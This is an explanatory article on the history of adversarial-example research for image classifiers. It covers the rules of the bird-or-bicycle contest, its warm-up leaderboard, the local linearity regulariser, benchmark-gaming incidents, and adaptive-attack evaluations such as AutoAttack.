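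Late on Friday night, the organisers collect the week's submissions and publish them all. They send each image to at least three human judges, called taskers. Each judge rates whether the image contains a bird, and whether it contains a bicycle, on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". To choose either end of the scale, a judge must be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. The image is valid only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. A toy, painting or cartoon of a bird or bicycle counts as one, so an image of a bicycle with a bird painted on its frame is invalid.

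The judges also outline the largest bird or bicycle. It must fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or hidden. It must be a real bird or bicycle, although a photorealistic computer rendering is acceptable. The flamingo photograph would fail if a fence post covered one leg or the bird was too far from the camera.

Brown and Olsson told attackers they could submit "absolutely any image" of a bird or a bicycle, using cameras, rendering software, image editors or generative models. The judges' instructions are much narrower, so a defence could win the contest even if it misclassified a distant flamingo as a bicycle.

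If the judges accept the photograph, the organisers notify the defenders, who can appeal to the review board if they think the image is ambiguous. The board can ask more judges or decide itself. Attackers can appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, because the organisers expect that uploading a similar image will usually be easier.

If the photograph is accepted and nobody has broken the defence before, the team wins the prize. Teams that break the same defence in the same week share the money, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting a few hours before a rival. The organisers set aside half of the prize pool for these payments.

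Requiring all the judges to agree protects defenders from doubtful images, but it also rejects some good ones. If each of three judges independently accepts a perfectly clear picture 90% of the time, all three accept it only 73% of the time. Repeated submissions can also get ambiguous pictures accepted. If each judge has a 20% chance of accepting a certain kind of ambiguous picture, all three accept it only 0.8% of the time. But a team that uploads ten such pictures a day for 90 days can expect about seven to be accepted, and defenders would then have to rely on their right to appeal.

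### From a submitted defence to the main prize

Anyone can submit a defence at any time. To be eligible, it must meet the 80% requirement on a private set of clean images and withstand every adversarial example that attackers have already submitted. It must also run in a standard software container and process at least one image a minute on a P100 graphics processor. Its code must be readable and use TensorFlow, PyTorch, Caffe or plain NumPy.

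The real test of a new model starts once attackers have it. Earlier attacks are a weak test because defenders can download the published images and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues noted that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first, because the defender can learn to recognise the inputs from any attack that ignores the defender's model.

The eligibility conditions do not exclude defences that give random answers, which the organisers of the NeurIPS 2018 contest had banned. An image might therefore fail to fool the defence when an attacker uploads it but succeed on another run. The challenge's organisers planned to rerun all the attack attempts before awarding the main prize, which would give each image at least one more chance.

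Brown and colleagues word the 80% requirement in three ways. The main text requires a model to reach 80% accuracy on the clean images. The contest overview lets it abstain on at most 20% of them. The eligibility rules require "perfect accuracy on 80%" of the set. Three hypothetical models, tested on 1,000 images, show that the choice of wording matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | 80% accuracy | Abstains on at most 20% | Answers at least 80%, with no errors |
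|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 850 | 100 | 50 | pass | pass | fail |
| Y | 780 | 30 | 190 | fail | pass | fail |
| Z | 800 | 0 | 200 | pass | pass | pass |

The last column uses the strictest reading of "perfect accuracy on 80%". The phrase could also mean just 80% accuracy, since a model that labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly is perfect on some 800 of them. The strict reading fits the contest better because Model X mislabels a tenth of ordinary photographs, so an attacker could probably break it by uploading a few.

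The organisers publish each eligible defence by the end of the week after its submission. At first the defence is unstaked, so attackers who break it get credit but no money. Every few weeks, the review board chooses the best defences to stake. It looks for entries that are easy to run and reproduce and have some chance of winning, and prefers those accepted by peer-reviewed venues. A team can also stake its own defence by paying the attackers' prize, and gets the money back if nobody breaks the defence.

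The first staked defence to remain unbroken for 90 days wins half of the prize pool. If several defences staked at the same time survive, they share it. The organisers had not decided the amount, and said they might give smaller prizes for shorter periods. Before paying, the review board examines every submitted adversarial image to confirm that those the judges rejected were invalid, because a single valid image among them would mean that the defence had already lost.

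### The powers of the review board

The review board would consist of researchers who had helped organise the contest. Its members would have considerable discretion at almost every stage:

- rule that a defence is too obscure or too hard to reproduce to be eligible;
- choose which defences to stake with the contest's money;
- consider requests to take part from attackers without an arXiv paper;
- decide appeals over ambiguous images;
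- overrule the judges in exceptional cases, with a public explanation;
- re-examine the rejected attacks before a defence wins;
- withhold prizes in exceptional cases, such as cheating.

Board members cannot win prizes. They must also recuse themselves when the board discusses a submission from someone with whom they have a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author, a colleague at the same institution, or a current or former adviser or student. Other researchers associated with the contest may submit attacks and defences but cannot win money for them.

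Five of the proposal's six authors worked at Google Brain. If those six had made up the board, the recusal rule would have required everyone except Paul Christiano of OpenAI to stand aside when a submission came from Google. Brown and colleagues did not say who would replace recused members or provide for members from outside the contest.

The organisers promised to release every image with each judge's anonymous identifier and answers. Outsiders could then have checked disputed verdicts, which would have limited the board's power over individual images. The board's choice of which defences to stake would have been harder for outsiders to question, because the criteria depend on the board's opinion of each defence's chances.

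### How much 90 days without a break would prove

A flawed defence can survive for 90 days because nobody finds its flaw in time. Suppose attackers have the same chance p of breaking it each week, independently of earlier weeks. Ninety days is about 13 weeks, so the chance of survival is

(1 − p)^13.

If the board stakes n such defences and each survives or fails independently of the others, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^13)^n.

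| Weekly chance of a break | One weak defence survives | At least one of 5 survives | At least one of 20 survives | Weeks until one defence's chance of survival is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 97% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 10% | 25% | 77% | 99.7% | 29 |
| 20% | 5.5% | 25% | 68% | 14 |

If a weak defence has a 20% chance of being broken each week, the 90-day rule is a fairly demanding test of a single defence, but at least one of twenty such defences would probably survive by luck. At a weekly chance of 10%, about five of the twenty would survive on average. If one staked defence in twenty is sound and the other nineteen face this 10% risk, then by Bayes' rule a given survivor has only about a 17% chance of being the sound one.

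These figures assume that the defences fail independently. If all twenty shared the same flaw and fell to the same attack, the chance of a survivor at p = 10% would be 25%, the same as for one defence. Real entries would probably lie between these two cases, since attackers often reuse a method that has worked before. The weekly chance might also fall once attackers had tried the obvious methods, or rise as a defence approached the main prize and attracted more attention.

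The board's selection would keep down the number of weak defences, but teams could get around it by staking their own. Suppose a team pays a stake s for the chance to win a prize D, and its defence survives with probability q. The expected gain is

q × D − (1 − q) × s,

which is positive if D is more than (1 − q)/q times s. For a weak defence with p = 10%, the prize has to be only about three times the stake. At 20%, it has to be about 17 times the stake. The organisers planned a large prize for defenders and small ones for attackers, so entering a weak defence could be a good bet.

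To estimate p for a real defence, the organisers would need to know how hard people had tried to break it. They could learn little about this from the list of submitted images, because attackers have the full model and can test images privately, then upload only those that work. The public record could look the same whether skilled teams had given up on a defence or nobody had tried, which was Schneier's complaint about cryptography contests. Asking teams to report failed attempts would help, but the draft includes no reward for doing so.

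### Abstention, prize money and the toy task

Brown and colleagues allow an obvious exploit, in which a defence tries to recognise images like those in the private test set, answers only for them and abstains on the rest. They state that abstaining on every adversarial input is acceptable. In that year's NeurIPS contest, by contrast, a legitimate image that a model failed to classify counted as a successful attack, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*.

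It is hard for a defence to succeed by abstaining heavily, because it must still answer for about 80% of clean images. It therefore needs a way to tell ordinary photographs from attacks, and attackers can study that method. Carlini and Wagner had broken ten published detectors that attempted a similar separation. A team might instead learn the contents of the private set by submitting many slightly different models, but the organisers reserved the right to run further tests to check for this.

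The rules do not measure how often a defence abstains on unusual pictures that were not made to fool it, such as a bird in heavy snow. A winning defence might abstain on most of them. Whether that matters depends on how the defence is used. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that can ask its owner to confirm who should receive a message when it is unsure. A self-driving car that cannot classify one in five objects has no such easy alternative.

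Schneier had objected that cryptography contests offered too little money to attract experts. That might also be true of this prize, especially since an attacker might have to share it. But researchers had already broken distillation, the ten detectors and most of the ICLR defences without any prize. The board's preference for peer-reviewed defences would help attract experts, because researchers gain more from breaking a well-known method than an obscure one.

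An attacker who finds a flaw can claim a small reward, but the defenders stand to lose half the prize pool, so they could offer the attacker more to keep quiet. The board could withhold the prize if it discovered such a deal, but a private agreement would be hard to detect. The best protection would be other attackers finding the same flaw independently.

Critics could also call the task artificial, because there is no practical need to distinguish birds from bicycles under attack. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised earlier defence papers for studying "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. The contest has a more realistic rule about what attackers may submit, but it doesn't involve protecting a real system either.

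Catherine Olsson, one of the organisers, answered this criticism in general terms in *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* (2019). She distinguished adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem from adversarial examples as a practical threat, and thought journalists and policy specialists often confused the two. On this view, a simplified task is useful if it isolates something researchers do not know how to do. One reader replied that many papers on undetectable changes never explain their motivation in those terms.

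Olsson's distinction justifies an artificial task, but it also limits what a win would mean. The organisers made the task easy by using two very different classes, allowing free abstention and excluding every doubtful image. If all defences failed even under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect success on harder tasks. A defence that survived would still need testing on tasks with more classes, partly hidden objects and a higher penalty for abstaining.

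## The claim to have solved the warm-up, and the advisory board, 2019 to 2020

The prize contest could not open until defenders had beaten the warm-up. Brown and Olsson announced the warm-up on 13 September 2018 and released the images and test programs. Fifteen months later, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a defence that scored 100% in every column of the leaderboard. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the claim with an advisory board.

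Brown and colleagues intended the warm-up to try out their infrastructure and to make sure that some defence could soundly beat a few fixed attacks, not to be a full test of robustness. They expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would beat those attacks but fail against others, and gave this as a reason for holding the full contest.

### Three attacks that use only the model's outputs

The methods of attack were fixed, but each one searched for its images by querying the defence under test.

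The first attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), came from Uesato and colleagues' 2018 paper on weak attacks. It produced 1,000 images within an ℓ∞ ball. SPSA estimates the gradient of the loss J from pairs of queries. The attacker draws a vector v that has +1 or −1 for each pixel, moves the image x a small distance c along v and then against it, and computes

estimated gradient = v · [ J(x + cv) − J(x − cv) ] / 2c.

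The earlier two-pixel model, with score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, shows why this works. If v is (1, 1), the formula applied to s gives (1, 1). If v is (1, −1), it gives (3, −3). The average of the two is (2, −1), the exact gradient. For a large image, the attacker needs to average many draws of v, and then takes steps as in PGD.

The spatial attack produced another 1,000 images by rotating and shifting photographs. It tries every combination of angle and shift on a grid, so 11 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts would give 275 versions of each photograph. The boundary attack produced 100 images, with the change measured by ℓ2 distance. It needs only the predicted label, like the attacks in the NeurIPS 2018 contest.

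None of the three attacks in the warm-up uses gradients computed from the model's parameters, so none is a white-box attack, even though the contest itself was to be fully white-box.

### Accuracy at 80% coverage

Defences in the warm-up had to return two logits, one for each class, instead of choosing when to abstain. The gap between the logits can serve as a measure of confidence. The leaderboard reports "accuracy at 80% coverage", which usually means the share of correct answers among the 80% of images on which the model is most confident. A model that gets eight of ten images right would score 100% if the two errors were its least confident answers, and 75% if they were its most confident.

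The published figures do not quite fit this reading. Three defences scored 4.0%, 8.0% and 95.0% against the boundary attack, but 4% of 80 images is 3.2 images. All three scores give whole numbers if they are counted over all 100 images. The contest could have produced such a count by setting the confidence threshold on clean photographs, so that the model answers for 80% of them, and then looking for confident mistakes among all the attacked images. Under that rule a defence could earn 100% by abstaining on every attacked image, which the contest would also have allowed.

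### The leaderboard

The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these results for the bird-or-bicycle task. The "common corruptions" column shows accuracy on pictures that were damaged, but not in a way designed to fool the model.

| Defence | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch ResNet, undefended, trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | 1 October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
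| Keras ResNet, undefended, trained on ImageNet | 29 September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | 17 January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | 14 December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Google Brain supplied the two undefended networks. The one trained on ImageNet already classified most rotated and shifted images correctly, but the SPSA attack almost always made it misclassify.

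About four months after the launch, Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and Xin Li of Lehigh University submitted TRADESv2. Zhang's team had won the defence track at NeurIPS 2018 with the training method TRADES. TRADESv2 closed nearly the whole gap, but its code was not public, unlike Qin and Uesato's.

### How the local linearity regulariser works

LLR stands for local linearity regulariser, a training method that Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) had introduced that July in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. The rest of the name suggests that the entry also used adversarial training. Uesato was not an author of the July paper.

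The method addresses a weakness of adversarial training with few PGD steps. PGD has to run at every training step, so developers are tempted to save compute by using fewer PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that networks trained with one or two PGD steps kept about 84% accuracy on ordinary images but had 0% under a strong attack. With four steps, accuracy under the strong attack rose to 46%. The networks trained with too few steps had learned an uneven loss surface, which caused the short attack used in training to miss errors that remained.

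Qin and colleagues therefore measured how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere in the permitted ball:

γ(ε, x) = maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |.

The term δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is the change that the gradient predicts for a perturbation δ. The actual change is the predicted change plus the error of the prediction, so

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x).

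If both terms on the right are small, no permitted change can raise the loss by much. Training minimises the average over images of

ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x) |,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and λ and μ set the weight of each penalty.

The curved two-pixel model from earlier, s = 0.1 − a − 0.5b + 20ab with changes of at most 0.1, illustrates the two penalties. With the score in place of the loss, the model departs from a straight line by 20ab, which is at most 0.2. When FGSM brightened both pixels by 0.1, the score predicted from the gradient was −0.05 but the real score was 0.15, so the attack failed. Removing the curved term makes γ zero, and FGSM then finds the error at once. The model is now easier to test but still not robust. Flattening the slope as well removes the error.

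Qin and colleagues show that, for the usual loss functions and under certain approximations, a small γ also limits the gradient term. They kept the separate penalty on that term because it helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the method needed two PGD steps where adversarial training used 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. Against a white-box attack that could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, the network kept 47% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16 levels, a separately trained network kept 6.1%, about the same as competing methods. The method's best result on CIFAR-10, at 8 levels, was 52.81%. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), one reviewer called the work technically sound but thought one of its propositions trivial. The reviewers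 assessed the method before the contest entry existed.

These results make Qin and Uesato's entry a serious candidate. They also suggest that its 100% result was due in good part to the warm-up's easy conditions: two very different classes, the option to abstain, and no white-box attack.

### What a perfect score can establish

If an attack succeeds on a share r of images, a defence survives n independently chosen images with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

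r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The limit r is about 0.3% for the SPSA and spatial attacks, with 1,000 images each, and about 3% for the boundary attack, with 100 images. If only the most confident 80% of images counted, the limits are 0.37% and 3.7%.

Each limit applies only to one attack at the settings used, on photographs like those in the test set. Even SPSA's limit of 0.3% would be far too high an error rate for the prize contest, where one confident mistake is enough to defeat a defence. At that rate, an attacker who ran SPSA on 2,000 new photographs would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one mistake.

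The small number of boundary images also makes the last two entries hard to rank. TRADESv2 failed on about five of 100 images, and LLR_ADV_TRAIN failed on none. If the two defences were equally likely to fail, TRADESv2 would still have all five failures about 3% of the time.

### Beating two attacks with four lines of code

Brown and colleagues wrote an uninteresting defence to show how little a good warm-up score might mean. It adds random noise to the image, runs an ordinary classifier, and replaces the logits with 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. They say the defence completely stops both pixel attacks.

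SPSA fails because the output is rounded. A tiny move along v or against it almost never changes the winning class, so both queries return the same numbers and their difference is zero. The boundary attack has to follow the line where the label changes, and it fails because fresh noise on every query keeps moving that line.

The underlying classifier is as fragile as before. An attacker with the code could use the unrounded logits and average the gradient over many draws of noise, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done against the ICLR defences.

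This trick does not help against the spatial attack, because a grid search does not follow a gradient or a boundary. But the undefended network trained on ImageNet already scored 92.2% against that attack, so wrapping it in these few lines of code might have produced scores close to those of TRADESv2. The rounding has a drawback under the scoring rule, because it gives every answer the same confidence and so leaves the defence no sensible way to choose which images to abstain on.

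Qin and colleagues had designed their method to prevent gradient masking, whereas the noise defence depends on it. The SPSA and boundary columns would show 100% for both, so someone has to read the code and run other attacks to tell them apart.

### The public record after April 2020

On the project page, the organisers write that the submission by Qin and others "has claimed to solve the warm-up", and that they are checking it with their advisory board and getting ready to open the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the page in an index of open-source software, preserves the note's date, April 2020, four months after the submission.

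The latest code change in the index is from 17 September 2020. Another software index, Good First Issue, gives the same date in its entry *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025. Both list the project under the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, although links on the page still lead to Google's account.

None of these records contains a verdict from the board or an announcement that the contest had opened, and none gives a reason for their absence. The page still invites defences for the warm-up. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) is the organisers' report on a separate, later contest with a similar name, run by researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and elsewhere.

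The note also does not specify who sat on the advisory board. The 2018 proposal had provided for a review board to decide disputes and prizes in the main contest, and the two boards may or may not have had the same members.

### What a panel would have to check

The record does not describe the board's procedure. The checks discussed here are those any panel would need to run on such a claim, judging by the rules and earlier failures.

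A panel would start by reproducing the scores with its own copy of the code and fresh random seeds, since SPSA and the boundary attack both depend on chance. Even the published baseline scores have changed. An early copy of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* gives the PyTorch network 12.8% against SPSA, and the later page gives 2.5%. In a companion table for handwritten digits, the early copy gives the undefended network 19.6% and the adversarially trained one 0%. The later page swaps the two scores, which is more plausible.

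The judges' own software needs the same scrutiny. In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition of 2020, entrants altered malware to evade three detectors while keeping it working. Fabricio Ceschin and Marcus Botacin reached the maximum score on 6 September. In the last hours Ryan Reeves matched their score, and the organisers declared him the winner because the tie-break was who had used fewer queries.

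In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, an organiser explains that he accidentally introduced a bug while fixing a small one. For the final five days, the system accepted every sample as working, even if it crashed. The scoreboard gave no sign of the error, and he noticed it only when Reeves sent in his solution, as the rules required of winners, and its tricks looked surprisingly simple. Ceschin and Botacin then took first place.

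The panel next has to check that the entry complies with the rules. This means reading its code for anything that reacts to the test itself, such as a memory of earlier queries, and deciding what the rules mean. The draft rules did not forbid random answers, so a panel could not reject the noise defence simply for being random.

Leakage of test data is harder to see in the code. The organisers had published the warm-up's images and evaluation programs, so a team could tune its model on the test without breaking any rule. A panel can deal with this by collecting new photographs of birds and bicycles and running the attacks on those.

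A team that can submit often enough can learn about even secret test images. ImageNet's image-recognition contest allowed two submissions a week to its test server. ImageNet (2015) announced in June that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November and 13 May. One account could have made about 47 submissions in that time. Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58% (BBC News, *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*). The organisers asked the team to stay out for a year and said that comparing its results with other competitors' would be unfair (*Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest*, 2015). Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed Ren Wu, a senior scientist, who told a reporter that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless (AIwire, 2015).

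Extra submissions can improve a team's best score by chance. Suppose a team submits 200 models that all have a true error rate of 5%, and their results vary independently. On a test of 100,000 images, the lowest measured error rate will be about 0.2 percentage points below the true rate. On 1,000 images, the gap is about 1.9 points. Real variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a team can also use each score to decide which change to try next. Brown and colleagues cited the Baidu case when they reserved the right to run additional tests in their own contest.

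A panel can check for gradient masking by running the tests from the ICLR study, beginning with a white-box attack on the logits. If that attack does worse than SPSA, the model is masking its gradients. Qin and colleagues' measure γ is a more direct test, because a large value means that gradients predict the nearby loss poorly. Their CIFAR-10 network lost 2.18 points of accuracy when they moved from a weaker attack to their strongest, while an adversarially trained network lost 5.64. A panel would need to repeat these measurements on the contest entry, which was a different model trained for a different task.

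The remaining check is to design new attacks for this particular defence, and it depends more than the others on the skill of the people doing it. A panel might combine a rotation with small pixel changes, search for unaltered photographs that the model gets wrong, or attack the confidence score that decides when the model abstains. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

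### Conflicts, expertise and time

How much of this work a panel has to do depends on the claim. A claim to have solved the warm-up concerns three named attacks and a scoring rule, so a careful rerun can nearly settle it. But the organisers wanted the attacks "conclusively" beaten before they opened the contest. If the noise defence doesn't meet that standard, the panel also has to judge whether an entry would withstand attacks outside the warm-up.

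Few people are qualified to make that judgement, and they tend to know one another. Uesato was first author of the paper that supplied the SPSA attack, and Brown and colleagues thank him for comments on their proposal. Most of the LLR paper's authors worked at DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google Brain, where five of the proposal's six authors worked. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone acted improperly, and Uesato's knowledge of weak attacks is a reason to take his entry seriously. But a strict rule on conflicts of interest would have excluded many of the best-informed judges, and without a list of members, outsiders cannot tell how the board handled such conflicts.

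Experts can also make mistakes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) repeats several criticisms of DeepSec, an earlier platform for comparing defences. DeepSec's developers tested defences with adversarial images made against undefended models, implemented some methods incorrectly, and reported averages. If a panel publishes its code and attack images, other researchers have a chance to catch such errors.

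Time matters because attacks keep improving after the first few months. The TRADES developers published a CIFAR-10 model and invited others to attack it. Ecosyste.ms' *TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization)*, a copy of their project page, records the results. The developers' own 20-step attack left accuracy at 56.61%. An outside attack lowered it to 53.44% in June 2019, and the best entry, from December 2020, lowered it to 52.92%. That last half-point hardly matters for a claim about average accuracy, but it amounts to 52 more errors on 10,000 test images, and any one of them would have broken the defence under the bird-or-bicycle rules.

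A panel that finds no confident mistake can report which attacks it tried and for how long, but it cannot certify that no such mistake exists. The draft rules allowed the entry to be published unstaked, with no prize money at risk. This would have let people outside the board join the search, though only those willing to work for the credit would have done so.

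## Checklists, standard attacks and leaderboards for image defences, 2019 to 2026

Most published defences never faced a contest or a review panel. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial examples above 3,000. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-test earlier defences. Researchers tried to make up for this by listing common testing mistakes, packaging strong attacks so that anyone could run them, and keeping public tables of results. By 2025 they were also testing whether AI agents could carry out the attacks.

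### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, includes a checklist for people who test defences. Each item is based on several faulty evaluations they knew of. Some items repeat the warning signs from the ICLR study, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Others help testers check whether their attack works at all.

One of the simplest checks on an attack is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged, and the measured accuracy was too high. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million.

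Another way to check an attack is to run it on something it should break. If a defence is randomised, the tester can fix its random choice at a single value. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty. The tester can also remove the protective parts and attack what remains, or try a new attack on a model that others have already broken.

Some reported accuracies are impossible for any defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes then gives them all the same answer and is right about 10% of the time. If a paper reports much higher accuracy under an attack of this size, its attack is faulty.

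Under the checklist, a paper on a defence that abstains, as in the bird-or-bicycle challenge, should include a curve showing how accuracy on ordinary pictures falls as the defence rejects more of them. Papers should also compare their results with the corrected scores of earlier defences, so if a paper claimed 99% and someone later reduced this to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

Carlini and colleagues warned against using the list as a pass-or-fail test. A useless defence could probably satisfy every item, and the adversarially trained networks of Mądry's group, among the strongest known, did not satisfy them all. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that papers could overstate robustness even when their authors tried to follow the guidelines.

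### Thirteen defences that fell to better adaptive attacks

By 2020 most defenders had accepted that they should test their own work with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the specific defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three other researchers estimated that the share of defence papers with such an attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and lowered the accuracy of every one under its own threat model.

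The thirteen defences were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose each to illustrate a different idea, but they reported every one they chose, whatever the result. It is also generous to say that "nearly all" of these papers tested adaptive attacks, since Tramèr and colleagues found no explicit analysis of such attacks in at least three. Some defences kept part of their robustness. The results are strong evidence that authors' adaptive tests were unreliable, but they do not show that every defence is worthless.

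Some of the tests had stopped too early. One defence combined several networks that its designers had trained to disagree about the wrong answers. They reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their attacks took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the test one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
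| Designers' test, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from badly distorted images and moves closer | 5% |
| The second attack, repeated on the images that were left | 0% |

A defence based on error-correcting codes failed the grey-picture test. The paper proposing it reported nearly 40% accuracy at a distance of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture solid grey. It also cited the fall in accuracy as the distance grew as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The defence's code passed the outputs through exponentials and logarithms that lost numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps, changed the loss and targeted each wrong label in turn. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 5% at a distance limit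 of 0.031.

Other defenders had tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adapted it enough. ME-Net deletes random pixels from a picture and reconstructs them. Its designers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction, but did not average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, ME-Net's accuracy under attack dropped from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training dropped from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone.

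### An attack with the wrong objective

Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder case. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to withstand attack.

One version combines an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with ten detectors, one per class. The cat detector, for example, is trained to give high scores to cats and low scores to altered pictures of anything else. When the classifier labels a picture "cat", the system runs only the cat detector and rejects the picture if the score is below a threshold.

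The designers built an attack on the whole system. It first alters a picture until the classifier mislabels it, then raises the highest score among the detectors for the nine wrong classes.

In an invented example of this mistake, the picture shows a bird, the classifier now labels it "cat", and the threshold is 0. The cat detector gives −1.0 and the dog detector −0.2. The attack works on the highest score among the wrong classes, so it raises the dog score to 0.5. This improves the attack's objective, but the system still rejects the picture because it uses the cat detector, which still gives −1.0. Even a perfect search for the highest value of this objective could therefore end on a picture that the system rejects.

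Tramèr and colleagues chose in advance which wrong label to target. If the target is "cat", the attack pushes the classifier to "cat" by a small margin and then raises only the cat detector's score. They ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of genuine pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, which uses only the detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%.

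Doubling the steps and starting from ten random points gained only one more percentage point, and they saw no reason in the design to suspect gradient masking. They stopped there, concluding that a much lower figure was unlikely, though they acknowledged that they had no proof.

Breaking the thirteen defences required no new techniques, only a careful reading of each defence and its code. Twelve of the teams behind the defences confirmed that the findings were accurate, and the thirteenth did not reply. This verification was quick and informal, but it worked because Tramèr and colleagues released their attacks and offered the teams the altered images.

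### How AutoAttack works

Few groups have the time or skill to tailor an attack to the defence in every new paper. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it, so they combined four attacks into a program called AutoAttack.

The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current size. It then returns to the best image so far and continues from there with the smaller steps.

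These two attacks differ in their loss. One uses the ordinary loss based on probabilities, which can fail when logits are very large, as with defensive distillation. For the other, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 5 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −500/1,000, which is still −0.5, so a defence cannot make this loss less effective by scaling up its logits. The loss is positive when another class has a higher logit than the true class.

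The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients and is limited to 5,000 queries. The program runs the attacks in sequence, each on only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, to produce the per-image score.

AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn and requires the fourth-highest logit, so it would not run unchanged on the two-class bird-or-bicycle task.

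Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which combines different attacks, on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Four CIFAR-10 results show why they combined different attacks. Two of these results are for a network by Pang and colleagues and for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero.

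| Defence | Reported accuracy | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

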